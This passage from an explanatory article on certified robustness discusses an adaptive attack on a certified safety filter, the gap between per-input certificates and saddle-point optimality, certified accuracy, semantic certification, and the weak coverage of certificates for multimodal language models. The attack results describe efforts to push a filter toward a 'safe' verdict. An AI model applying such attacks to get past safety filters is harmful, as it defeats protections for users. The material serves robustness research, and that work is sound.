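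Attacks on the same system show how far apart the two kinds of bound can be. An adaptive attack at the certified budgets raised the probability of a "safe" verdict to about 74%, and to about 90% with four extra tokens, but it needed 99.995% to get past the filter. Certification was also slow, at about 500 seconds per input on one H100 GPU.

### Safe within a budget or best among all models

A certificate covers one model, one input and one budget, whereas a saddle point would prove that no other model has a lower worst-case loss. The model at a saddle point can still be poor. In the earlier example with one normally distributed feature, the classifier at the saddle point gets 31% of attacked examples wrong, and no classifier does better. A model that gives the same answer to every input has an unlimited certified radius but may be wrong most of the time, so researchers usually report certified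 accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model is both correct and provably stable.

Every certificate also assumes a fixed set of attacks. A certificate that bounds the Euclidean length of a perturbation does not cover a rotated image or a reworded question, although either may leave the meaning unchanged. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that fuse several sensors against some of these semantic transformations. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses text prompts to define changes of shape, size or style, so its guarantee depends on how well the prompt matches the real change.

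Generative models have the least protection. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), current certificates suit individual components such as image encoders and mostly do not cover modality fusion, text generation or instruction following. Even the voting method for LLaVA certifies only the category of the most common answer, so two answers in the harmless category may contradict each other.
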